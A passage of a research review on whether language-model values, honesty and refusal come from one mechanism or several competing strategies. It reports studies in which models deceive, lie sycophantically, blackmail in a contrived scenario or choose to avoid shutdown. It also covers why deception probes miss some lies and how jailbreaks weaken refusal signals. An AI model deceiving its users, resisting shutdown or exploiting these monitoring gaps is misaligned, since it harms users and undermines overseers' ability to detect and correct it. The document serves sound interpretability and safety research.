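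One experiment used pairs of answers written so that one supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, training with an algorithm called DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53. When the opposing answers were preferred, which went against what the model had learned earlier, the model moved only part of the way toward them. Another algorithm, PPO, which penalizes a model for moving away from its starting point, changed almost nothing. A value that persists through a later training stage therefore isn't necessarily deeply fixed, since the data in that stage may not oppose it or the algorithm may limit how far the model moves.

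Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), the team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the supervised part of post-training. These models scored very similarly to the finished models on tests of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini. A reader of the post objected that Google's reinforcement learning might be bad at teaching safety, in which case the result is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could do.

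When supervised data cause bad behaviour, removing the offending examples often doesn't help, according to *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a June 2026 paper by the same Google DeepMind team. They studied two odd traits of Gemini, a refusal to believe that the year is 2026 and a tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived scenario. They trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, using answers written either by Gemini 3.1 Pro or by models without these traits. Both traits appeared with Gemini's answers and mostly disappeared with the others.

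The team then changed only the 734 prompts in which one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with another model's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and 540 role-play prompts. A model with no examples of a kind of situation seems to fall back on what it learned from similar ones, and only good examples of that situation seem to override this. The 50 privacy answers in Bakman's experiment worked the same way.

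### What persists from pretraining

Two papers from 2024 argued that post-training leaves earlier tendencies largely in place. Qi and colleagues proposed that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, so a user who gets a model past its usual opening can often get the rest of the answer. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues described models as elastic. Comparing saved versions of a model, they found it easier to train a later version back towards an earlier one than to train the earlier version towards the later one. When they fine-tuned aligned models in the opposite direction to their alignment training, the models quickly returned to their pretrained behaviour.

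Ji and colleagues think aligned models revert toward their pretrained behavior because of the amount of data used in each stage. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes the theory, pretraining data vastly outnumber alignment data and so influence the model much more strongly. The theory also predicts that the more thoroughly developers align a model, the faster it reverts, because it has moved further from its pretrained state. Ji and colleagues' experiments supported this prediction.

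In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the influence of pretraining directly by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the pretraining text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well when the stakes are high. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving someone or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the one trained on the synthetic documents chose it 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rates were 34% and 9%.

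This is strong evidence that pretraining can influence a finished assistant, but the size of the gap partly reflects what post-training left out. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with dangerous requests and toxic content, not with deception or power-seeking by an AI, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge. Post-training that covered the tested situations might have narrowed the gap further.

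Two of their other results are hard to explain if the balance depends only on how much data shows each behaviour. In the first, a third model was trained on documents about AI systems that behave badly. It chose the misaligned option 51% of the time before post-training, but less often than the ordinary model afterwards. The researchers suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to suppress. In the second, adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of pretraining, with about a tenth as many tokens, worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the model that received them late made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that received them throughout.

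The text at the end of pretraining also affects how well a model retains behaviour it learns later. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that this text changes how much a habit of refusing harmful requests erodes under the same later training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of a Qwen model that had both learned a desired behaviour from example answers. One had first been trained on documents describing the behaviour. After further training on unrelated, harmless material, that version lost much less of the behaviour, though the researchers ran this test only once. What persists seems to depend on when the model learned it and whether later data cover the same situations, as well as on the amount of text. None of these studies supports the idea that post-training simply replaces what came before.

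### Separate strategies or learned conditions

These results could mean that a model has several strategies and training changes how much weight each one gets, or that it has a single policy with learned rules such as "contradict the user if the question starts like this". As in the experiments on deployment context, the outputs alone don't always show which explanation is correct.

The readings do differ on what a cue should bring out and how far a correction should spread. If a cue gives weight to a separate malicious strategy, it should bring out all of that strategy's behaviour, including behaviour that never occurred in training. Weakening that strategy should also make the model safer under every cue that leads to it. If the model has learned separate conditions, each cue should bring out mostly what the model learned under that condition, and a developer would have to correct the behaviour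 under each condition separately.

Dubiński's results favour a single general strategy. A request for a Python string led to harmful opinions and advice on many subjects, although the bad training examples contained only code. Ordinary chat training removed nearly all of this behaviour, even under the coding prompt. Most of Bakman's results favour separate strategies. Each dataset produced bad behaviour in its own area, and general safety training didn't correct it, but a few examples from the same area did. The directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers were also nearly at right angles across the three subjects, which they would not be if one malicious strategy produced all the bad behaviour.

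One of Murray's experiments is especially hard to explain by a shift in weights. The researchers put other exchanges in the input before asking Tülu 3 about a real invention. According to the log-odds formula, examples of the model rejecting claims about inventions should have made it more likely to reject the next one. The model did make this mistake more often after those examples than after examples of correct answers. But even with ten examples of rejection, it made the mistake less often than with no examples at all. Murray and colleagues suggest that the habit is tied to a short question at the very start of a conversation, because it always occurred there in training. Any text before the question, whatever its content, would then remove that condition.

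Learned conditions can also depend on wording in ways that make little sense as evidence about a character. In one of Dubiński's experiments with inoculation prompting, the training prompts told GPT-4.1 to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and the data hinted that the character was Hitler. When later instructed never to adopt unexpected characters, the model took on the Hitler persona in a substantial share of answers, even though the instruction, taken literally, is evidence against that character. With a different training prompt, only close paraphrases had this effect, so such cues may not be typical.

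Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning both changes the model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies that apply only in certain contexts. Mixing in good data, or training on good data afterwards, mainly reduces the general tendencies. This fits Tülu 3, whose mistaken denials came partly from one question format and partly from a general readiness to contradict. It also fits Gemini, whose confusion about dates returned when the team deleted the relevant prompts instead of supplying better answers. However, an account with both kinds of tendency can fit almost any result unless someone says in advance how large each should be.

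It is unclear whether the old behaviour is gone or dormant, as with the general solution that the Markov-chain network lost. A model that behaves well after being trained on 10,000 good answers may still contain a complete malicious strategy with a tiny weight, or only a few leftover rules about code.

An experiment with two cues could help show whether a model has learned one malicious strategy that both cues bring out, or a separate condition for each. Researchers would train a model on mostly good data in which both fish recipes and Python tasks come with harmful answers, and confirm that each cue brings out broad misalignment. They would then train it further on harmful answers about fish that always end with a proverb, alongside harmless answers that never do. If there is one strategy, the proverbs should also appear in harmful answers under the Python cue, whereas if there are two conditions,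 they should appear only under the fish cue.

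## Is honesty one mechanism or several?

To tell the truth knowingly, a model needs a representation of what is true and a mechanism that determines whether it says so. A model could have several representations and only one mechanism, or the reverse. The competing-strategies position requires several mechanisms, but most research has looked for representations because probes can find them.

### How a truth probe works

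To train a probe for truth, researchers run true and false statements through a model and record the activations v at one layer. They then fit a direction w and a constant c so that the score

w · v + c

is high for true statements and low for false ones. They usually report the probe's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. To test transfer, researchers apply the probe, without retraining it, to statements of another kind.

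Successful transfer shows that the two kinds of statement share something the probe can detect, but that something may not be truth. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier probes that had picked up negation, writing style or how probable a text was.

Failed transfer is even harder to interpret. Suppose, for example, that truth shifts the activations for statements of kind A by one unit along a direction shared with kind B, and by three units along a direction specific to A. Statements of kind B shift by one unit along the same shared direction, and by three units along a separate direction specific to B. Random variation has a standard deviation of one unit in every direction, and the probe is the difference in average activations between true and false statements.

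| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC if A and B share no direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A | B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| A and B together | Either | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The probe trained on A nearly fails on B even though a shared direction exists, because it has mostly learned features specific to A. The probe trained on both works well even when A and B share no direction, because the sum of their two directions separates true from false statements of both kinds. A model can therefore have a general representation of truth despite poor transfer, and a good joint probe doesn't prove that the model uses one.

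### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth also work on others, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The test statements covered five kinds: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical (telling a jury the correct information). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. These probes also detected some lies that models tell to reach a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

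The probes mostly failed on two other sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One set contained sycophantic lies, in which the model replaced its own answer to an exam question with the user's. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the paper counted true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on that second set scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, ranking them backwards, as one would expect if it had learned to detect literal truth from reversed labels. Few people would call a true statement a lie because it broke such an instruction, so the failure on sycophancy matters more.

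When the researchers trained one probe on all the data, it did about as well on every dataset as the best specialized probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it.

They could also predict transfer from the directions themselves. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets, and a version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more explained 98%. Al Zami and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the weighted version with other data, 67% against 41%. Ordinary cosines near zero, like those between Li's misalignment directions for medical advice and insecure code, may therefore understate how much two directions have in common.

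### General and specific directions

To separate general directions from specific ones, the researchers trained a probe on all the data, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first general direction correctly classified about 85% of logical statements and every insider-trading answer. After also deleting directions shared by only some datasets, the researchers could still train a probe that worked on one dataset but performed close to chance on the rest. The model therefore has truth directions that range from very general to very specific.

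The steering results were different. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much more probable the correct answer was than a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along specific directions raised the difference in log probability by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. An increase of 0.05 raises the ratio of the two probabilities by only about 5%. The gains were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so steering mostly made the model more confident and corrected few mistakes.

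The questions were all factual, which favours directions from factual data. The direction specific to sycophancy did worse than the general one. The paper suggests that the general direction may just be a sum of specific directions that the model does use, as in the last row of the table above. But the experiment shows little about what makes a model lie, because it tested how well a model recalls facts when nothing encourages it to lie.

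The researchers also compared chat models with their pretrained versions. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They propose that post-training makes the network's representation of sycophantic lying less similar to that of other falsehoods, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Greater sycophancy could also be what lowers the probe scores. If post-training makes a model more willing to believe its users, fewer of its changed answers are lies, so a truth probe has fewer lies to detect.

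### Probes for particular lies

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect an intention to deceive. They gave a Gemma model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and trained the probes to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens so that the probes couldn't use the truth of the completed statement.

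Across 2,000 such probes, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choices of layer, facts and tokens each explained less than 3%. On ten datasets of deceptive answers, probes with the standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement reached 0.721. When the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, the average rose to 0.797.

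That last figure is somewhat inflated, because they picked the probes after seeing the test results, and the best of many probes owes part of its score to luck. But luck is unlikely to explain the largest gain. On a dataset of models contradicting facts they know, the standard probe scored 0.374, and one trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. A monitor therefore needs several probes. Even so, a single mechanism could produce lies that look different inside the model because the situations differ.

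Al Zami and colleagues studied a lie that can read the same as an honest reply, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered elsewhere. Nearly every lie in this dataset is a denial, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

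In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the three main persona directions, which run from honest characters to deceptive ones, scored 0.71 to 0.72 on these replies. Random directions could also score well above chance, and the range that contained 95% of them extended to 0.733. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so even random directions could probably separate them to some extent.

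Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question, so that only the questions and the model's knowledge differed. This direction scored 0.793 in the Llama model. It also beat random directions in a Mistral model and, narrowly, in a Qwen model, but not in a Gemma model, for which they had only 34 lies. They say the result is consistent with the direction tracking what the model knows, but doesn't establish that it does or show how the model produces a lie.

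### Is a sycophantic answer a lie?

A probe's failure to detect lies is informative only if the examples really are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model may contradict an earlier answer because the prompt has changed its belief. After they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, although it nearly always dropped more obviously fictional roles once told to stop role-playing.

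In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) apply a similar argument to sycophancy. They took exam questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from a source that seemed reliable than when it came from the user. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The models behaved much the same whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, although a model trying to please the user should have treated these cases differently.

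They also compared models on a set of questions where half of the suggested answers were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted suggestions from a credible source much less often (27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5). A model can therefore score well on resisting sycophancy partly because it tends not to accept suggestions, even from credible sources.

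In two small open models, the researchers then found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, whose removal was predicted to make sycophantic answers less likely, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but they also became less likely to accept valid corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the sycophancy search with new examples. Sycophancy and accepting valid corrections therefore depend on some of the same parameters, but not all.

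If Shapira and colleagues are right, an AUROC of 0.55 on sycophantic "lies" doesn't necessarily mean the model has a separate representation of truth for them. In some cases the model may have come to represent the user's answer as true, and a working truth probe should then classify it as true.

Other experiments suggest that models often agree with a user's claim while still representing it as false. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's opinion made models sycophantic whether or not the user claimed expertise, which is odd if the models were weighing evidence. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with correct and incorrect claims, using only questions the models could answer correctly. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with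 a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. If the user's opinion had simply led the model to represent the false claim as true, the two directions should have stayed similar.

The two sets of results may both be right, because the questions differ greatly in difficulty. Vennemeyer and colleagues used items such as 18 − 12, where a user who says 5 is unlikely to persuade the model. Shapira and colleagues used harder exam questions and used another model to pick the most plausible wrong answer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also used exam questions, with users who claimed to be experts, so the sycophantic answers it studied could include both lies and changed beliefs.

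### From representing truth to telling it

Researchers who want to find out what decides whether a model tells the truth have to change its behaviour without changing what it knows. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) did this with attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In twelve open models, Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with correct and incorrect opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

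Silencing the shared heads in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that the model registers the user's error but agrees anyway.

This is better evidence about the deciding mechanism than a probe can give, but it doesn't fully support the interpretation that these heads supply the model's judgement of truth in both tasks. If they did, silencing them should have made the model worse at both. The model may have another way to judge isolated statements, in which case the heads may merely pass on the judgement when a user disagrees. In the 70-billion-parameter models, silencing the heads no longer had a clear effect, which Pandey attributes to other parts of the network doing the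 same job.

Pandey also tested agreement with opinions that are neither true nor false. Many of the same heads were involved, but they wrote along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Separate directions can therefore come from the same parts of a network, so we can't count mechanisms by counting directions.

Training can also change what a model says without removing the signal that a statement is false. Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to make Llama 3.3. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. The new post-training seems to have changed how the model acts on that signal.

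Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to separate mechanisms by steering. Steering their models towards sycophantic agreement hardly changed agreement with correct claims, and steering them away from genuine agreement hardly changed agreement with incorrect claims.

These two results are weaker evidence than they look, because a single direction for agreeing with anything would have produced both. Before steering, the model already agreed with all the correct claims and almost none of the incorrect ones, so agreement with correct claims couldn't rise and agreement with incorrect ones could barely fall. The stronger evidence is that steering still worked after the researchers removed from each direction the part it shared with the others. Praise for the user also had its own direction, which they could steer with little effect on agreement, so at least flattery seems separate from accepting false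 claims.

If an intervention stopped one kind of lie without changing how often the model tells other kinds or what it knows, that would be evidence that several mechanisms determine whether a model lies. In Pandey's experiment, silencing the heads affected one kind of lie without changing what the model knew, but the experiment didn't test whether this also makes a model more willing to, say, hide insider trading. Al Zami and colleagues steered a Llama model towards deceptive personas in 27 scenarios where it had a reason to hide a fact. Average disclosure fell from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering along two random directions had no such effect. Nobody has yet tested whether steering towards deceptive personas also makes the model agree with users' mistakes.

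Smith and colleagues expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms, each specific to its situation. They also describe a case in which a regular behaviour has no mechanism of its own. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, moves that open a line of attack for another piece, without any part that represents them, because it finds each one through a general search for good moves. Honesty in a language model could likewise be a by-product of whatever the model is doing in each case.

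### Reasoning makes models more honest

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Before You Lie* that giving models time to think usually makes them more honest. If deception were a strategy that competed with honesty on equal terms, that time might help either one. They gave models dilemmas with an honest option and a deceptive one, such as whether to correct a manager who praises you for a colleague's analysis. Choosing honesty meant a loss, such as missing out on a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models recommended an option either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

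The models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately, and less often as the drawbacks of being honest grew. Reasoning made the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models more honest, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest, though the amount of reasoning made little difference. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

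Yuan and colleagues argue that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. When they reworded a dilemma, sampled a new answer or added random noise to the activations, deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They compare deception to a small region that a model easily leaves as it reasons.

Much of this difference follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice and is honest 80% of the time both times. If 100 answers change from honest to deceptive, another 100 must change from deceptive to honest to keep the rate at 80%.

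| First answer | Number | Change on the second occasion | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 800 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Deceptive | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Deceptive answers are four times as likely to change because they are a quarter as common. This is true regardless of what produces the answers, so a higher rate of change under resampling is not evidence that deception is inherently less stable. The same applies to rewording, as long as the original wording does not differ systematically from the new ones.

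Two other tests avoid this problem. Yuan and colleagues took equal numbers of cases in which reasoning had changed the answer from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest, and asked for the model's choice after every sentence. Runs of honest choices lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones. They also moved gradually from the activations just before one answer to those just before another of the same kind. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the choice stayed the same throughout for every pair of honest answers, but not for about one in six pairs of deceptive answers. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it stayed the same for all pairs of both kinds unless they added noise.

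One dominant disposition can explain these results, but so can two competing strategies of unequal weight. On the one-trait view, most dilemmas put too little pressure on a model to overcome its honesty, and deceptive answers come from the few dilemmas where the pressure is near the threshold. This fits well with the finding that models are honest less often when honesty requires giving up more. On the competing-strategies view, an honest strategy has most of the weight, and the text the model produces while reasoning shifts more weight to it.

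The reasoning only partly reveals the choice. Yuan and colleagues cut off Gemma's reasoning just before it revealed the decision and asked Gemini to predict the outcome. Gemini was correct for about 97% of the reasoning that led to honesty but only 53% of the reasoning that led to deception. Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% figure as no better than chance, but this undersells the result, because Gemini predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest cases. In their balanced sample, about 95% of its predictions of deception were therefore correct. Roughly half of the deceptive decisions were visible in the reasoning, and the other half looked like honest ones.

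In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the activations before deceptive answers resembled one another less than those before honest answers (average cosine similarity of 0.88 versus 0.94), whereas a single deceptive strategy should look much the same from one dilemma to the next. Models also differed in which dilemmas they answered honestly only after reasoning. When two models were compared, on average only 17% of the dilemmas where this happened in at least one were common to both. These results suggest one honest default with scattered exceptions that differ between models, much like the accidental habits that Murray and colleagues traced to separate training datasets.

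Some of the exceptions may not involve deception. The models tended to choose the last option, and reasoning raised honesty more when the deceptive option came last. Honesty in these dilemmas was therefore competing at least partly with a habit of picking the last answer. The models were also only recommending what someone else should do, and a model that advises a user to give a colleague credit might still take the credit itself.

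## Is refusal one mechanism or several?

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model has to recognize the harm and then decline. A failure at either step leads to the wrong answer. For example, a model may decline a request it represents as harmless or carry out one it represents as harmful. The 2024 finding that a single direction controls refusal left open which step that direction belongs to.

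### Judging harm and declining

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions that a model refused and for harmless ones that it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful instructions that the model carried out were closer to the harmful average at the end of the instruction, but closer to the harmless average by the end of the prompt. Harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused shifted in the opposite direction. The model therefore seems to register harm first and settle on a response slightly later.

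The researchers also extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, such as one about making a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

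The result for the refusal direction is hard to interpret, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. When a reader of Zhao and colleagues' post about the paper raised this, the reply was that the direction mainly triggers words that express refusal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' slides, adding the direction produces "No" even for a harmful request, as if the request were safe. A push towards the word "No" could therefore hide a small change in how harmful the cake seems to the model, and neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would be a fairer test. The result for the harmfulness direction doesn't have this problem, since a push towards refusing wouldn't produce "Certainly".

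If recognizing harm normally leads a model to decline, its separate representations of harmfulness and refusal are two steps of one process, like representing the truth and telling it, rather than two competing strategies. Competition would have to occur within one of those steps, or between declining and something else. Judging harm looks less unified than declining. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more alike. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* similarly reports that different kinds of harm have related directions but don't converge on a single one.

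### Eleven ways to say no

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others concerned incomplete or ambiguous requests, tasks the model can't do, and questions that treat it as a person. The last was mistaken refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

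In a Gemma model, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions for the same kind, extracted from different sets of prompts, had average similarities above 0.95, so the differences between kinds aren't just noise. Yet steering along any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more of the requests it should refuse, it also refused more harmless ones. At the highest steering strength, every direction made the model refuse at least 98% of the requests it should refuse and at least 88% of the harmless ones.

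At that strength, though, the model refuses nearly everything, so any effective direction would look the same. The paper acknowledges that the curves differ at moderate strengths. A fairer comparison takes directions at whatever strength produced the same rate of correct refusals. Five of them reached exactly 98% at one of the strengths tested:

| Direction | Steering strength | Harmless requests refused |
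|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 66% |
| Ambiguous requests | 60 | 71% |
| Professional advice | 30 | 82% |
| Incomplete requests | 100 | 88% |

The paper's two sets of figures for the incomplete-request direction at strength 100 differ by 6 percentage points, so the smaller gaps in this table may mean nothing. The gap between 65% and 88% is probably real. The trade-off is similar across directions but not identical.

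A shared core explains how such different directions can do nearly the same thing. Suppose that the direction for each kind of refusal is

d = √a · core + √(1 − a) · addition

where the core is the same for every kind, and the additions are at right angles to the core and to one another. All the components have length one. The cosine similarity between any two kinds is then a, and steering with strength m moves the activations by √a · m along the core. If a is 0.5, the directions look only half alike, but each still moves the model 71% as far towards refusing as the core itself would. As a goes from 0.4 to 0.6, this figure goes only from 63% to 77%. The additions can then affect how the model phrases a refusal.

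But one core isn't enough to explain all the similarities. In Gemma, the cosine similarity was 0.92 between the directions for crimes and hate speech, and 0.69 between those for incomplete and ambiguous requests. If the kinds had only the core in common, the similarity between any two would be the product of their shares of it. Multiplying 0.92 by 0.69 would then give the same result as multiplying the similarity between crimes and incomplete requests (0.40) by that between hate speech and ambiguous requests (0.56). The first product is 0.63 and the second is 0.22, so related kinds must also share some components with each other but not with the rest.

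The researchers looked for the core with sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features in Gemma by how much more often they were active for refused requests than for harmless ones that the model answered. At the middle of the three layers they studied, any two of the top-1,000 lists shared at least 767 features. The paper also reports 893 features common to all eleven lists, which can't be right if some pairs share only 767. The overlap is weaker evidence for a core than it seems, because steering with more than about ten features mostly added noise. Steering with ten features per kind does support a core, since it reproduced much the same trade-off.

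The additions showed up in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for tasks it can't do, it cited its own limitations every time it refused a harmful request. Asked about stealing money from an old lady, for example, it replied that a text-based AI has no body. The effect was less consistent in Llama, which often cited safety even when steered along directions unrelated to safety.

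The kinds of refusal also differ in subject matter, so the directions could reflect the topic rather than the reason for refusing. To test this, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but give the model a different reason to refuse. When they rewrote the safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Rewriting them as unclear requests didn't make the model ask for clarification more often. The first result suggests that the directions at least partly reflect the reason for refusing.

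Deleting directions gives less consistent results than adding them. Deleting a safety direction removed most of Gemma's safety refusals but left 34% to 45% of its refusals to answer incomplete, ambiguous or impossible requests and questions that treat it as a person. This suggests that these refusals have another source. But when two directions were built from different selections of prompts in the same safety dataset, deleting one removed 76% of Gemma's refusals overall and deleting the other removed 2%, so a failed deletion may only mean that the researchers estimated the direction badly.

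### Refusing from ignorance

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared just two reasons for refusing, using sets of closely matched questions. In one set, the user asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, a resident of the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress, or the building's management office. A model should decline the first for lack of knowledge and the second for privacy, and should help with the other two. The study used 213 such sets and tested three models, each before and after further training on both kinds of refusal.

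The knowledge and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. In the eleven-way comparison, Gemma's direction for tasks it can't do had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.69 with the safety and policy directions, including the one for mistaken refusals. Matching the questions removes differences in topic, which may explain the higher similarities. But a request for a made-up person's phone number may also look like an invasion of privacy, so matching may itself make the two kinds of refusal more alike.

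Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line halfway between them. Two directions at right angles would score 0.71 on this measure, so these values indicate less overlap than they appear to.

Son and colleagues found that probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge questions than the other way around. A probe trained to separate requests refused for safety from their harmless counterparts was 81% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions. A probe trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety questions, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. A simpler explanation is that the probe trained on knowledge questions learned to detect the invented names in the unanswerable ones, which would make it very accurate on knowledge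 questions (95% to 96%) but not on safety questions.

They propose that a model first commits to refusing and then, in its last layers, specifies why. The words associated with each direction fit this description. The shared direction is associated with words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". The order of the steps is less certain, because the probes' lopsided performance already appeared in early layers, and activations generally grow larger in later layers, which could exaggerate a late difference.

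The training results are better evidence that the shared component affects behaviour. When Son and colleagues trained models only to admit ignorance, refusals on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 21% to 31% in Llama, from 12% to 24% in Qwen and from 57% to 70% in Gemma. The starting rates are surprisingly low, since Arditi and colleagues found that similar models refused nearly all harmful requests. Son and colleagues also did not compare this training with training on unrelated material. Still, refusals rose in all three models, as we would expect if admitting ignorance and refusing harmful requests share a mechanism.

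### What jailbreaks add

A jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose that safety training fails because a model's capabilities can conflict with its safety goals, and because the training can fail to carry over to areas where the model is capable.

The idea of conflicting goals is a version of the competing-strategies position. If the goals of being helpful and avoiding harm both influence the answer, a jailbreak can succeed by shifting weight from one to the other. Failures caused by gaps in safety training don't require competition, because a model with a single policy would also fail on inputs the training didn't cover, much as Park's networks failed on new Markov chains when they relied on retrieval.

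Evidence from inside models suggests that both explanations may be right. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts to answer. If the harm signal survives, the failure lies between recognizing harm and refusing. A gap in coverage is a more natural explanation when the harm signal is also weak. *HARC* also reports that training models to tie the two directions together made them safer without reducing their general capabilities. This supports the idea that a weak link between recognizing harm and refusing is part of the problem.

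Marks and colleagues suggest instead that some jailbreaks exploit faults in how the network portrays the Assistant. They compare this to changing how a character behaves by getting the story's author drunk. On this account, the network still portrays the Assistant, but badly, rather than switching to a more compliant character or weighing one goal against another. This is plausible for inputs whose content gives no reason to expect a different character.

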